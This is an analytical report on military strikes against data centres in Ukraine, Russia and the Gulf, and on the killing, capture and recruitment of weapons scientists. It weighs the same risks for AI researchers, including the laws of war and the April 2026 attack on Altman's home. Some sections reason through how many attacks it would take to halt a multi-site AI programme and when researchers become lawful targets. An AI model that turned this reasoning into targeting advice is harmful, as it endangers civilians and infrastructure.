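Russia began hitting Ukrainian data centres regularly in September 2026. A strike on Kyiv on 23 September disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes*. Russia's defence ministry says the targeted data centres process intelligence or carry internet traffic for Ukraine's armed forces. The Kyiv Independent describes the campaign as an attempt to damage the economy and make civilian life harder. Both accounts could be true, because a single data centre can serve both soldiers and civilians.

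The Ukrainian hosting firm MiroHost lost its Kyiv data centre on 23 September, but the loss affected only about one customer in 20 because the firm had reserved computing power in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Its president gave this account to Scientific American, whose article Interfax-Ukraine summarised.

Ukraine retaliated on 8 October with a drone attack on a data centre at Sasovo, south-east of Moscow, that belongs to Yandex, Russia's leading technology company. The attack started a fire and shut down the site, which had tens of thousands of servers. It was unclear at first whether the data centre was the target, because it stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies the defence industry. Ukraine's intentions became clear when drones hit Yandex's sites in Kaluga and Vladimir within days. On 14 October, drones hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest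 bank, was building at Balakovo. Attacks on the social media company VK and the Russian tax service followed.

Ukraine wanted to disrupt military planning and communications. The Armenian site Mitk quotes an anonymous senior official familiar with the operation, who said Ukraine also wanted to show the Russians that it could carry out such attacks too.

The strikes interrupted email, payments, food delivery and many websites that rented space from Yandex. Sberbank said its services were running normally, which is unsurprising because the Balakovo site was not due for completion until 2027. The sites hit in October made up about 11 per cent of Russia's data centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026), as summarised by the Serbian newspaper Kurir. By November, most services were working again, and Yandex had restored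 access to about 97 per cent of its cloud customers' affected data. The rest was permanently lost. Full repairs could take up to six months.

Russia continued its campaign after the retaliation, striking the server rooms of a Ukrainian telecoms company in November and a data centre in Dnipro on 2 December. CNews, a Russian technology site, reported the Dnipro attack but gave no information about the damage. Soon afterwards, Russia's defence ministry claimed to have destroyed another data centre near Kyiv, but the ministry is the only source for that claim.

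### What the strikes show about an AI race

Iran was retaliating for air attacks, Russia was trying to wear down Ukraine, and Ukraine was hitting back. None of these governments was trying to win an AI race, and all of them were already at war, so the strikes are weak evidence of whether a government would start a war over AI. But they show that a government at war will treat data centres as targets, even if private companies own them and most of their users are civilians.

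The effect on Russian AI is uncertain. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) and ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) both reported a setback. Yandex said in 2021 that Sasovo housed two of its three supercomputers, which it uses to train its main AI model. Daily Sabah's *Drone hits data center of Russia's 'Google' in 1st for Ukraine war* reported that the company declined to say whether the October attack had damaged them. If the attack did damage them, sanctions will make their American chips hard to replace.

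Martin expects a minimal effect on the worldwide race because Russia is so far behind. A Kremlin-aligned university puts the gap with the United States and China at as much as three to five years. Sberbank, which develops its own model, says the gap is six to nine months, but it has an interest in looking competitive.

The sites were also small by the standards of frontier AI. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* describes the one at Kaluga, which has a capacity of 63 megawatts, about a twelfth of what Project Rainier draws. Nobody has yet tested how well a site of Rainier's size would withstand an attack or how quickly its owner could rebuild it.

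The repair times are the most useful evidence about how such attacks could affect an AI race, because a delay of six months or more, if it slowed the whole country, would be about as long as the American lead over China.

### Halting a programme spread over many sites

No published study appears to work out what it would take to halt AI development across the United States or China, but a simple example gives an idea. Suppose a country has 20 equal sites, and each attack has an 80% chance of putting a site out of action. An attacker that struck all 20 would leave four working on average, and would have about a 1% chance of stopping them all. For an even chance of stopping them all, each attack would need a nearly 97% chance of success.

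An attack that failed to halt the programme could still delay it. If four sites survived with a fifth of the original computing power, research that had needed three months would take 15. The country could shorten this by taking chips away from ordinary customers. If customers had been using half the computing power before the attack, and researchers took over everything that survived, the same research would take seven and a half months. The attack would then have delayed the research by four and a half months and started an open war with a nuclear power.

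The attacker would also have to keep striking, because the target country could rebuild. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, report that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year. At $50 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for roughly 13 gigawatts, or almost 18 sites the size of Project Rainier. Chips and transformers take time to make, so a country could not replace its losses at once, but it would already be building more capacity. China would probably find it harder than the United States to replace its losses, because export controls already limit its supply of chips.

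Some parts of the American industry are much more concentrated than the example assumes. *Dateline Ashburn* (Marx, 2025) reports that Ashburn, Virginia, has the world's densest cluster of data centres, and quotes a local congressman who thinks northern Virginia is becoming more of a target than Washington. An attack there could badly disrupt the internet, but it would do less to stop companies training frontier models at sites such as those in Indiana and Texas.

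Distance also protects China and the United States. Each would need long-range weapons, or agents inside the other country, to attack the other's data centres. By contrast, the Gulf sites are within 200 miles of Iran, and Russia and Ukraine are neighbours.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

The UN Charter forbids one state from using force against another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Training an AI model is not an armed attack, so a preventive strike on a rival's data centre in peacetime would be illegal on almost any reading of the Charter, even if the rival's army used the building.

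Once a war has begun, international humanitarian law governs what each side may attack. Kubo Mačák, an expert in that law whom Mitk quotes, explains that a data centre is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage. A data centre that stores military intelligence or runs the army's AI tools could meet both conditions. Even then, the attacker must take precautions to protect civilians, and must not attack if the expected harm to them would be excessive compared with the military gain.

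These rules make the 2026 cases hard to judge from outside, because the armed forces' use of commercial clouds is usually secret. Mehr, an Iranian news agency, concludes that Iran's strikes were legitimate because the data centres supported American operations. That is Iran's own claim, and Iran would have to show that it was true of each site. Joseph Jarnecki, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, thinks the strikes on data centres probably broke international humanitarian law, and worries about the precedent as people depend more on digital services. The Balakovo site is especially difficult to judge because an unfinished data centre does not yet contribute to military action, so Ukraine would have to base its argument on the site's intended use.

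A frontier AI site could become a lawful target without its owner intending it. If a developer runs a military system on the same chips that serve the public, an enemy has a stronger argument for attacking the whole building. Defense.info calls this mixing of commercial and military work a liability. Separate buildings would help protect the civilian one, but they would cost more and might show an enemy which one to attack. The United States is in a weak position to object to a broad definition of lawful targets, since its own military manual allows attacks on some economic targets that sustain an enemy's war effort.

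### Building abroad

The main arguments for building American AI sites overseas are speed and money. In the United States, developers face delays getting power and permits, and some communities have blocked new data centres. Gulf states offer cheap energy, quick permits and ample capital. In July 2025, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommended continuing to build secure data centres with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to keep either country from overtaking the United States in computing power.

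Iran's strikes weakened that case. Aaron Bartnick, a technology official in the Biden White House, told the Wall Street Journal that the war had "flipped a lot of that math on its head". Brookings lists other dangers that would exist even in peacetime. A foreign government could demand access to data or use its control of the site as leverage, and spies might find it easier to steal model weights. The United States might also become committed to defending the country that hosts its chips. A rival might think it safer to hit an American company's property in the Gulf than in Indiana.

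Brookings thinks the choice of where to build should depend on what each site does. Answering users' questions works better from a site near the users, whereas training can happen almost anywhere. This suggests building abroad mainly to serve nearby customers and keeping most training at home. Losing an overseas site would then interrupt a service that other sites could take over, but losing a training site could set back the next model by months. This division would reduce the risk of theft less than the risk of delay, because overseas sites would usually still need a copy of the weights to serve the most capable models.

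### Burying and defending data centres

Ukraine has been moving digital infrastructure underground, Russia says it will do the same, and Emirati officials have raised the idea. There appears to be no public estimate of the cost of burying a large AI site. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the 5-gigawatt Emirati campus would cost $250 billion, so burying it would add $25 billion even if it raised the cost by only a tenth. A buried data centre would still need outside power and a way to get rid of its heat, so an attacker might be able to shut it down without reaching the chips.

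An analyst at the Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, suggests cheaper measures, such as protective screens around generators and ventilation equipment, and nets to hinder aerial reconnaissance. These could limit the damage from a small drone but would do little against a cruise missile. An executive at the insurer MSIG USA told CNN that there are few ways to harden what is essentially a large warehouse full of very expensive equipment.

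No air defence system stops every attack. Iran sent more than 2,800 drones and missiles towards the UAE during the war. If defenders had shot down 95% of them, about 140 would still have got through. Shooting a drone down may not save the target, either: Help Net Security attributes the first damage in Bahrain to debris from a downed drone. Brookings warns that defences are costly and may not be reliable against a long series of cheap drone swarms. Governments also tend to protect oil refineries and desalination plants before data centres, and aviation law generally forbids companies to jam or shoot down drones themselves without official permission.

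For ordinary services, keeping copies in another country is probably the best protection for the money, as MiroHost found. Some governments prevent this by requiring data to stay within their borders, and Russia's strict rules limit how much its companies can copy abroad. AI developers can also protect their existing models by storing copies in other countries. But Mint, an Indian newspaper, notes that small, scattered facilities cannot replace the large clusters needed to train advanced AI. To keep training after an attack, a developer would need a second cluster with spare capacity, and at these prices few could afford to leave one idle.

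## The killing and capture of weapons scientists

A government can copy its data and rebuild its plants, but some of the knowledge a weapons programme needs exists only in the heads of its staff. Rival governments have attacked these people for that reason. Assassination is the most common method on Horschig's list.

### How many cases there have been

Political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark have gathered nearly 100 cases between 1944 and 2025 in which scientists were killed, captured, injured or threatened, according to Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*. At least four states have targeted scientists, from nine national nuclear programmes. The United States and Israel have allegedly carried out the most attacks, and Britain and the Soviet Union carried out some of the others. Since 1950, the most frequent targets have been scientists working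 for Egypt, Iraq and Iran.

Whitlark had earlier identified 48 cases, about half as many, in NDISC's *Targeting the Talent* (2022), a talk at the University of Notre Dame. NDISC, the university's international security centre, describes those cases as killings. Whitlark remarked that 48 is a small number if killing scientists works and a large one if it doesn't. The newer total is probably higher mainly because it includes people whom a state captured, threatened or wounded, though the deaths of June 2025 also added to it. Horschig's total of 70 differs because her list includes attacks on buildings, leaves out mere threats and stops in 2023.

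Totals differ even for one country. Jordan and Whitlark count ten people in Iran's nuclear programme killed between 2007 and the war of June 2025. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* counts six. Some deaths have no agreed cause, such as that of Ardeshir Hosseinpour, a physicist at Isfahan who died in 2007. Researchers also count different things, so a bomb that kills one scientist and wounds another could be counted as one attack, one killing or two victims.

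### The Second World War

On 18 December 1944, an American intelligence officer named Moe Berg attended a lecture in Zurich by Werner Heisenberg, a leading physicist in Germany's nuclear programme. Berg had a pistol and orders to shoot Heisenberg if he said anything to suggest that Germany was close to a bomb. *The Battle for Brilliant Minds* (Rehman, 2025) recounts that Heisenberg gave no such hint, and told Berg on a walk afterwards that Germany had all but lost the war. Berg did not shoot him, and the Allies later found that Germany had been nowhere near a bomb, so killing Heisenberg would have gained them nothing.

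According to Tobey's *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets* (2012), American planners considered kidnapping a German atomic scientist as well as killing one. Tobey thinks governments turn to such plots in desperation, when they believe their survival is at stake and see no military or diplomatic way out. That describes the Allies' fear in 1944 fairly well.

After Germany lost the war, the victors took its scientists. The United States brought over more than 1,600 German specialists, who helped build its rockets and its chemical and biological weapons. In a single operation, Soviet troops put about 3,000 scientists, engineers and technicians on trains heading east, along with their families. By the late 1940s, hundreds of Germans were working on the Soviet bomb at a secret facility near the Black Sea. Capturing a scientist can be worth more than killing one, because the captor gains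 what its rival loses, but it is rarely possible without first occupying the country.

### Egypt and Iraq

In the early 1960s, German engineers were helping Egypt build rockets, and Israel feared that they would carry unconventional warheads. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, sent the engineers letter bombs and threatened their relatives. Most of the Germans left within a few years, but West Germany had also been offering them jobs at home, so it is unclear how many would have left because of Mossad's campaign alone.

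The campaign against Iraq's programme also reached Europe. In June 1980 an unknown killer murdered Yahya el-Meshad, an Egyptian physicist working for Iraq, in a Paris hotel. Many suspected Israel, but no court has established who did it. That year, Mossad also allegedly bombed the home of an Italian engineer, Mario Fiorelli, and the offices of his firm, SNIA Techint. Jordan and Whitlark describe the bombings as a warning to Europeans working on the Iraqi project. Israel bombed the Osirak reactor the following year, which suggests that its leaders thought the warnings had not been enough.

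### Iran from 2007 to 2020

Between 2010 and 2012, bombs killed four Iranian scientists and wounded a fifth, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative. Most outsiders blamed Israel. The fifth scientist, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, was wounded in 2010 and became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation in 2011. He later served in parliament and ran for president.

In November 2020, attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh outside Tehran with a remote-controlled machine gun. Fakhrizadeh had led Amad, Iran's secret nuclear weapons programme, which officially ended in 2003 or 2004. He also led its successor, the Organisation of Defensive Innovation and Research (SPND). Israel did not claim responsibility, though few people doubted that it was behind the attack.

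### The war of June 2025

When Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, it killed nine senior nuclear scientists in the first wave. Jordan and Whitlark find the killings unusual in three ways. Israel attacked many scientists at once, whereas earlier attackers had usually targeted individuals. It bombed the nuclear facilities at the same time. It also immediately took responsibility for the killings and explained their purpose.

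Israel's armed forces eventually named 11 dead scientists. Avaz's *Izraelci su ubili najmanje 14 naučnika iz iranskog nuklearnog programa* reported that Israel's ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, told the Associated Press the total was at least 14. The Institute for Science and International Security added eight names from the Iranian media to Israel's 11, for a total of 19, but found no public evidence linking any of the eight to Amad or SPND. One was the wife of a scientist on the Israeli list. Another seems to have died because a building opposite his home exploded. The higher totals may therefore include people Israel never meant to kill.

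Many of the scientists' relatives also died. The last scientist Israel killed before the ceasefire was Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber, who ran an explosives group at SPND. According to Iranian media, an earlier attack on 13 June missed him but killed his 17-year-old son.

### The killings of 2026

The killings resumed when Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again in February 2026. Hossein Jabal Amelian, the head of SPND, was among the dead. On 28 March, airstrikes on the city of Borujerd killed the organisation's head of research, Ali Fouladvand, and members of his family, according to Iran International's *Research chief of Iran suspected nuclear weapons program killed in airstrikes* (2026). Iranian media described Fouladvand as "an ordinary citizen". He had survived an attack in June 2025 that killed his wife.

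The Irregular Warfare Initiative says dozens of weapons scientists were killed in the two wars, but does not list them. It also reports that Israel struck a compound near Tehran to which scientists had reportedly moved their weapons work. If so, the first round of killings had not ended the work, or at least Israel did not think it had.

In June, the United States and Iran announced a deal to halt the war. AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026) reported that the attacks had by then killed much of Iran's political and military leadership, including the supreme leader, but that Iran had replaced its leaders quickly and kept fighting. An organisation can fill a commander's post in a day, but replacing a specialist may take much longer because the successor needs specialist knowledge.

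A campaign meant to stop one country from getting a bomb could help someone else build one. Kelsey Davenport, an American arms control expert quoted by the radio station WWBL, warns that some of the surviving scientists may be willing to sell their expertise to other states or to armed groups. She thinks the risk of nuclear material reaching the black market is low now but would rise if Iran's government collapsed.

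### Recruiting scientists under threat of death

The United States reportedly used the threat of assassination to recruit Iranian scientists. Slashdot's *America's CIA Recruited Iran's Nuclear Scientists* quotes an investigation by David D. Kirkpatrick for The New Yorker, in which Kevin Chalker, a former CIA officer, said the Pentagon had suggested sending commandos to kill key scientists. The CIA proposed asking them to defect first, arguing, in Chalker's paraphrase, that "if they say no, then you can kill them." The White House liked the idea. A more senior CIA official confirmed the outline of Chalker's account.

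Kirkpatrick also used internal CIA documents and interviews with other former officials, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site. This makes the account more credible than one man's memoir, although Chalker claims that his work prevented an Iranian bomb and has an obvious interest in saying so. The quoted passage shows that the CIA planned its approach with killing as the alternative. It is weaker evidence of how many scientists were threatened, or of whether the United States would have carried out the threats.

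The CIA also staged academic conferences to find Iranian scientists it might recruit, according to ProPublica. Hvylya reports that information from the defectors contributed to Stuxnet, the 2015 nuclear deal and the American strikes of 2025. The United States could not have obtained this information by killing them. Recruitment deprives the rival programme of an expert and also reveals what the programme is doing, and a government that is unsure how close its enemy is to a bomb may need that information more than it needs the expert removed.

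Intelligence about scientists can also mislead. ProPublica reports that Iraqi chemists and biologists repeatedly attended international meetings before the 2003 Iraq war, and that American spies took this as a sign of secret weapons work. That interpretation helped persuade the Bush administration that Saddam Hussein still had a weapons programme, when he did not. A state that chose its targets on similar evidence could kill people who had nothing to do with weapons.

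### The case that killing scientists works

The Institute for Science and International Security makes the most detailed case that the killings of June 2025 did lasting damage. It concedes that Iran coped with the earlier losses, which were few and spread over many years. But in 2025 Israel killed a large part of the senior staff at once. Of the 11 people on the Israeli list, nine had worked on Amad, all had ties to SPND, and six had been senior managers there. Their average age was 60.

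Together, the scientists covered most of the specialised work that turns enriched uranium into a weapon, including explosives, computer simulation and the measurement of tests. The institute particularly emphasises management experience. People working on one part of a secret programme may know little about the others, so the few who understand how the parts fit together are very hard to replace. The Irregular Warfare Initiative reports that Israeli intelligence had concluded years earlier that perhaps fewer than forty people in Iran had this combined knowledge.

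Fear could also deter scientists whom Israel did not attack. During the war, Israel used social media to warn a much larger group of scientists that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons. It also offered rewards and safety to informants, so a young physicist might have to worry about colleagues informing on him as well as about an Israeli attack. Zarka told the Associated Press that anyone asked to join a future weapons programme would think twice.

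The institute argues that a country can forget or lose knowledge, in response to the common objection from people who question the value of such attacks that knowledge cannot be bombed. It believes that the most recent and sensitive work probably existed only in the minds of a few people, because Iran was worried about leaks. Israel also destroyed a copy of the programme's archive in Tehran, so any successors would have less to learn from.

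Some of the institute's own evidence, however, suggests that part of the scientists' knowledge survives. At meetings in 2003, Amad's leaders discussed how to preserve its work while scaling down the program. Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, one of those killed in 2025, wanted the team to document everything it had done, and a colleague said they should not lose good staff. Israel stole a large part of the records in 2018, but there may be copies it never found. Ten of the 11 had also held university positions, where the institute says some of them helped build a pool of recruits for secret work. The Irregular Warfare Initiative claims that, as far as anyone knows, none of the scientists' knowledge survives in writing. That claim looks too strong, at least for the older work.

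### The case that it fails

Jordan and Whitlark think that killing scientists may delay a nuclear programme but is unlikely to destroy one. They note that thousands more may be working in Iran. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat who specialised in non-proliferation, told the Associated Press that Iran has replacements in the next rank down who are less qualified but will get the job done in the end. An Iranian official claimed that hundreds of scientists could take the place of the dead. The president of Shahid Beheshti University, which lost five scientists, admitted that filling the gap would take time.

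The disagreement about numbers is smaller than it looks because the figures count different groups. Most of the thousands work on reactors, fuel and other tasks that need no knowledge of weapon design, while the forty or fewer could design and assemble a bomb. Losing a third of the smaller group could matter a great deal even if the larger one was almost intact. But the dead were senior, many of them near the end of their careers, and their deputies had presumably learned part of the work.

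The attacks could also make a government more determined. Jordan and Whitlark argue that the public often sees scientists as civilians, and that a state can turn the dead into martyrs, gain support and redouble its efforts. Iran's government has tried to make martyrs of its dead scientists. For example, *National Elites Day* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, honours the scientists and academics who died in the two wars as martyrs. This is good evidence of how the government wants Iranians to see the dead, but it does not show how Iranians feel or whether more of them want to work on a bomb.

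Tobey concluded in 2012 that such attacks had modest advantages at best, giving the attacker some delay and some deniability. He weighed these against the risk of retaliation, a lower chance of a diplomatic settlement, and more difficulty for inspectors trying to monitor a secret programme. Later events support his point about inspectors. Within a week of Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring more enrichment and threatening to limit inspections. Tobey also expected that a government that believed its existence was in danger would give little weight to legal and moral objections.

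Both sceptical assessments have limits. Tobey was writing about a handful of covert attacks, and deniability was one of their main attractions. Israel gave up deniability in 2025 and killed far more people. Jordan and Whitlark published their article during the war, too early to observe its effect on the programme. Their doubts rest on earlier cases, and in most of them the attacker killed only one or two people at a time.

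### What evidence could settle the question

Israel and the United States also destroyed Iran's enrichment plants, so Iran's lack of a bomb does not show that the killings worked. Suppose rebuilding the plants would take three years, training new weapon designers would take two, and Iran could do both at once. Iran would then be three years from a bomb even if Israel had killed nobody. But if Iran could recover enough of its existing enriched uranium to do without the plants, the lack of designers would account for the entire delay of two years. Iran may also have decided not to build a bomb for now, in which case neither delay would explain why it has none.

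It would help to look at enrichment and weapon design separately, because the loss of plants mainly affects enrichment and the loss of these scientists mainly affects weapon design. If inspectors or spies found that Iran had uranium and working laboratories but could not restart its design work, that would strongly support the Institute for Science and International Security. If the design work resumed quickly under younger staff, Jordan and Whitlark would look right. This test is imperfect, because Israel also hit laboratories and workshops used for weapon design.

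The universities might provide some public evidence. Researchers could compare the nuclear engineering faculty at Shahid Beheshti with similar faculties that the war also disrupted but that lost nobody. A larger fall in research at Shahid Beheshti would suggest that the dead were hard to replace. Resignations and fewer applications across all the country's nuclear courses, but not in other kinds of engineering, would point to fear. A rise in applications would fit the idea that the attacks had strengthened people's resolve. None of this would reveal much about secret recruitment.

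The effects of the older killings are somewhat easier to isolate, because nobody was bombing Iran's facilities at the time. Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew during the attacks of 2010 to 2012, and by 2021 it was enriching to 60 per cent, so a few killings clearly did not stop the programme. But Stuxnet and international sanctions were also affecting it, and the victims included weapon specialists whose loss would not affect how much uranium Iran enriched. The best evidence may come only when historians can read Iran's internal records, as they did with Iraq's after the fall of Saddam Hussein.

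The evidence so far suggests that isolated killings have caused short delays, and that killing many senior people at once could delay weapon design for longer. No known case shows that killing scientists was enough to end a programme.

### The attacks on two Russian drone makers

In the summer of 2026, attackers tried to kill the heads of two Russian companies that make military drones. A gunman shot Andrey Cherezov in Tula, the Kyiv Independent reported on 29 July in *Russian FPV drone developer reportedly wounded in Tula assassination attempt*. He survived in serious condition. On 4 August a car exploded near Yekaterinburg, gravely wounding Vladimir Tkachuk and killing his driver, according to CBS News' *Russian drone factory director seriously injured in car explosion* (2026). Nobody had claimed responsibility for the car bomb when CBS News reported it. Ukraine is an obvious suspect in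 both cases, since the two companies were supplying the war against it.

The Russian newspaper Izvestia pointed out that the European Union had imposed sanctions on Cherezov's company six days before the shooting, but this does not show that the sanctions led to the attack. At least seven of the 11 Iranians on Israel's list had also been under sanctions, most likely because sanctions officials and military planners both look for people who matter to a weapons programme.

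The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a database of AI incidents. One entry, *Assassination Attempts Target AI Drone Developers in Russia-Ukraine War*, describes the victims as AI developers and claims that the attacks aimed to disrupt AI-enabled weapons. The entry is labelled as AI-generated, with a warning not to treat it as the OECD's official view.

News reports give little support to the label, and "drone makers" is the accurate description. Cherezov's company made the Ovod and Tkachuk's made the Upyr, both first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. The Kyiv Independent calls such drones cheap and relatively easy to produce, and does not mention AI in its report on Cherezov. Some drones of this kind have software that can follow a target by itself, so the companies may have used a little AI, but their directors' work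 would still be very different from developing frontier models.

The two attacks are still the nearest precedent in a technology that companies are developing now, often with civilian parts and methods. But they are a poor guide to how losing a leading researcher would affect a field. According to the Ukrainian government, Russia planned to produce 7.3 million first-person-view drones in 2026. An industry of that size can lose a director with little effect on total output, particularly when the product is simple and other companies already make it. The attackers may have cared more about revenge or frightening other manufacturers than about slowing production.

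Iranian accounts also describe one or two of the people who died in June 2025 as AI specialists. One is Majid Tajan Jari, whose home was opposite a building that exploded. The Institute for Science and International Security could not establish whether Israel had targeted him or whether he had any role in the weapons programme. Iranian sources disagree about whether the other man worked on AI or taught international relations. Neither case is good evidence that a state has killed someone for working on AI.

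## AI researchers and executives as targets

No government is publicly known to have attacked an AI researcher to gain ground in the AI race. Frazier, who argued in July 2025 that AI experts need protection from foreign states, takes all his examples of state attacks on experts from nuclear weapons programmes. A covert killing could pass for an accident or an ordinary crime, so the lack of a known case does not prove that there have been none. But the publicly known government pressure on AI staff is milder, and consists of recruiting them, prosecuting them and restricting their travel. Private individuals appear to have carried out the violence against AI executives so far.

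### Whether a few people set the pace of AI

Frazier argues that a small number of experts have a large effect on how fast AI advances, and his evidence is mostly the amount of money companies and investors spend on them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered many of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta also set up a $15 billion superintelligence team and hired the head of another AI company for it. One of OpenAI's co-founders raised billions of dollars for a start-up that had shown the public little more than a sparse website.

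Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Altman was describing a competitor's offers, and Frazier himself calls the figure somewhat unbelievable. Frazier also points to OpenAI's staff, who demanded Altman's return after the board dismissed him in 2023. They thought the company needed him, but many also owned shares that would have lost value if it had collapsed.

The small size of some teams is better evidence. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, studied the roughly 200 researchers behind DeepSeek's models and found that about a quarter had spent time at American institutions. Frazier infers that the United States could have delayed DeepSeek by stopping those 50 or so people from going home, though he does not recommend it. If progress depended only on the number of researchers, losing a quarter of them would turn a 12-month project into a 16-month one.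 But DeepSeek would have hired other people, so the delay would probably have been shorter unless the 50 included most of the leaders. The Hoover study also found that more than half of the researchers had never left China to study or work, so the United States could not have held them back this way.

AI companies also keep much of their knowledge when someone leaves. In a follow-up to its work on model weights, RAND describes the know-how behind AI progress as spread across code, documents, conversations and people, which makes it hard to protect from spies. For the same reason, killing one person would not destroy it. Unlike Iran's weapon designers, who worked in secret, DeepSeek has published papers on its methods and released its models for anyone to use, so researchers elsewhere in China could continue much of its work.

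Staff turnover is a rough test of how much individuals matter. OpenAI lost the group that founded Anthropic in 2021, and its chief scientist and chief technology officer both left in 2024, yet it is still one of the leading developers. Unlike the victims of an attack, however, people who resign can hand over their work, and most of those who left OpenAI stayed in the United States, so the country kept their skills. Losing many senior people at once could do more harm, as it may have done in Iran.

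AI is also doing more of the research. If models can write the code and run the experiments, a company can more easily replace the people who did that work. The few people who choose which experiments to run might become more important for a time, because each of their decisions would direct much more work. They would lose that importance if AI learned to make those decisions too.

This evidence suggests that losing one well-known researcher would hardly slow a national AI effort. Losing most of a leading team might delay one company by months, but its domestic competitors would carry on.

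### Recruitment, spying and travel limits

A government can gain more by recruiting a rival's AI researchers than by killing them, with much less risk of war. The same is true of weapons scientists. The United States has the most to lose from recruitment because so many of its researchers come from abroad. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the country in 2023 had been born or educated abroad. It also reports that 38 per cent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences took their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. Beijing tries to attract such people through programmes such as Qiming. So far most have stayed, and the same article reports that 72 per cent of AI researchers educated in China work at American institutions.

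Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that the Chinese Communist Party has both tempted and coerced AI researchers to come to China (Lohn, 2026). His example of temptation is the Thousand Talents Program, which offered scientists abroad money and posts in China. His example of coercion is Operation Fox Hunt, a campaign to bring back fugitives in which Chinese agents have pressured people living in other countries and their families. Fox Hunt officially targets people accused of corruption, so it is good evidence that China can coerce people abroad, but weaker evidence that it often does so to AI researchers.

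Recruitment and spying can overlap. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026, had received an offer to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, according to OODA Loop's *Insider threats are AI developers' next hurdle*. A foreign company that hires such a person may gain both a skilled employee and a former employer's secrets. An insider with the same kind of access could also sabotage a model, though Ding's case concerned only copying.

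China has also restricted travel by its own AI staff. In early 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared they might give away secrets or be detained by the Americans as bargaining chips. China believed this had happened to a Huawei executive whom Canada arrested in 2018. Soon afterwards, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. These measures make spying and recruitment harder, but they keep researchers away from foreign colleagues and could make jobs in Chinese AI less attractive.

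The United States has sometimes driven away people it needed. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the country would revoke the visas of some Chinese students, including those in critical fields. President Trump later said Chinese students were welcome. Lohn thinks American policies that repelled foreign talent have helped China's recruiters.

Stricter vetting could also lead to a loss of talent. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* considers a secret US government AGI project modeled on the Manhattan Project. Standard government background checks can take months or years, and investigators might be unable to clear many researchers from China. Excluding all researchers from China would make the project less exposed to spies, but it could lose more talent than any foreign recruiter has ever taken.

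### When the law allows an attack on a scientist

In peacetime, a government that sends agents to kill a researcher abroad violates the other country's sovereignty and the victim's right to life. Since 1976, executive orders have also forbidden US officials to take part in assassination.

In a war, the main protection is the rule of distinction, which requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbids them to aim attacks at civilians. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Frazier thinks it is unclear whether AI experts have this protection. He quotes Michael Schmitt, an expert on the law of war, who argues that the answer usually depends on the case.

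The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed a test in 2009. A civilian takes a direct part in hostilities only if an act meets three conditions:

- it is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects;
- it causes that harm directly, in a single step, or is an integral part of a specific military operation that does;
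- its purpose is to support one side in the conflict against the other.

Research usually does not meet the second condition, because other people must build, deploy and use a weapon before it harms anyone. But the ICRC's guidance does not bind governments, and the United States rejects parts of it.

Under the ICRC's test, a civilian who improves the general reasoning of an AI model that her company sells to both the public and the army remains a civilian, even if soldiers use the result. If during a war she adjusts the model to choose targets for that night's air strike, she is probably taking a direct part in hostilities and may lose her protection while she does so. An engineer who keeps the army's system running from the company's office is harder to classify. That office might also be a lawful target, like a data centre that runs military systems, and the presence of civilian staff would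 not automatically rule out an attack.

According to Frazier, the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual treats scientists who work for or with the armed forces as combatants. This is clearly true of scientists in uniform. It is doubtful for civilian contractors, because the manual also lists work in a weapons factory far from the fighting as an example of what is not direct participation in hostilities.

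Frazier also cites a 1989 memorandum by Hays Parks, an American army lawyer, on what the American ban on assassination covers. Parks gave the civilians who worked on the American atomic bomb as an example of people important enough for an enemy to attack lawfully in wartime, and concluded that such an attack would not be assassination. Frazier misreads the memorandum as finding that the ban protects civilian scientists in key positions in a vital weapons programme. A rival at war with the United States could quote Parks to justify killing an American AI researcher, if it could show that the researcher's work was comparably vital to the war.

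If anything, this mistake strengthens Frazier's case for clearer rules. He argues that governments would be less likely to attack AI experts if they could not use a loose standard to justify it. But a government willing to secretly kill a foreign researcher in peacetime would already be breaking the law, and a more precise definition of a combatant would do little to stop it.

### The attacks of April 2026

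In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. It set fire to a driveway gate but injured nobody. According to FBI agent Villalobos's *Criminal Complaint* (2026), a man struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair about 90 minutes later and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at the scene. They found kerosene and a document listing names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors.

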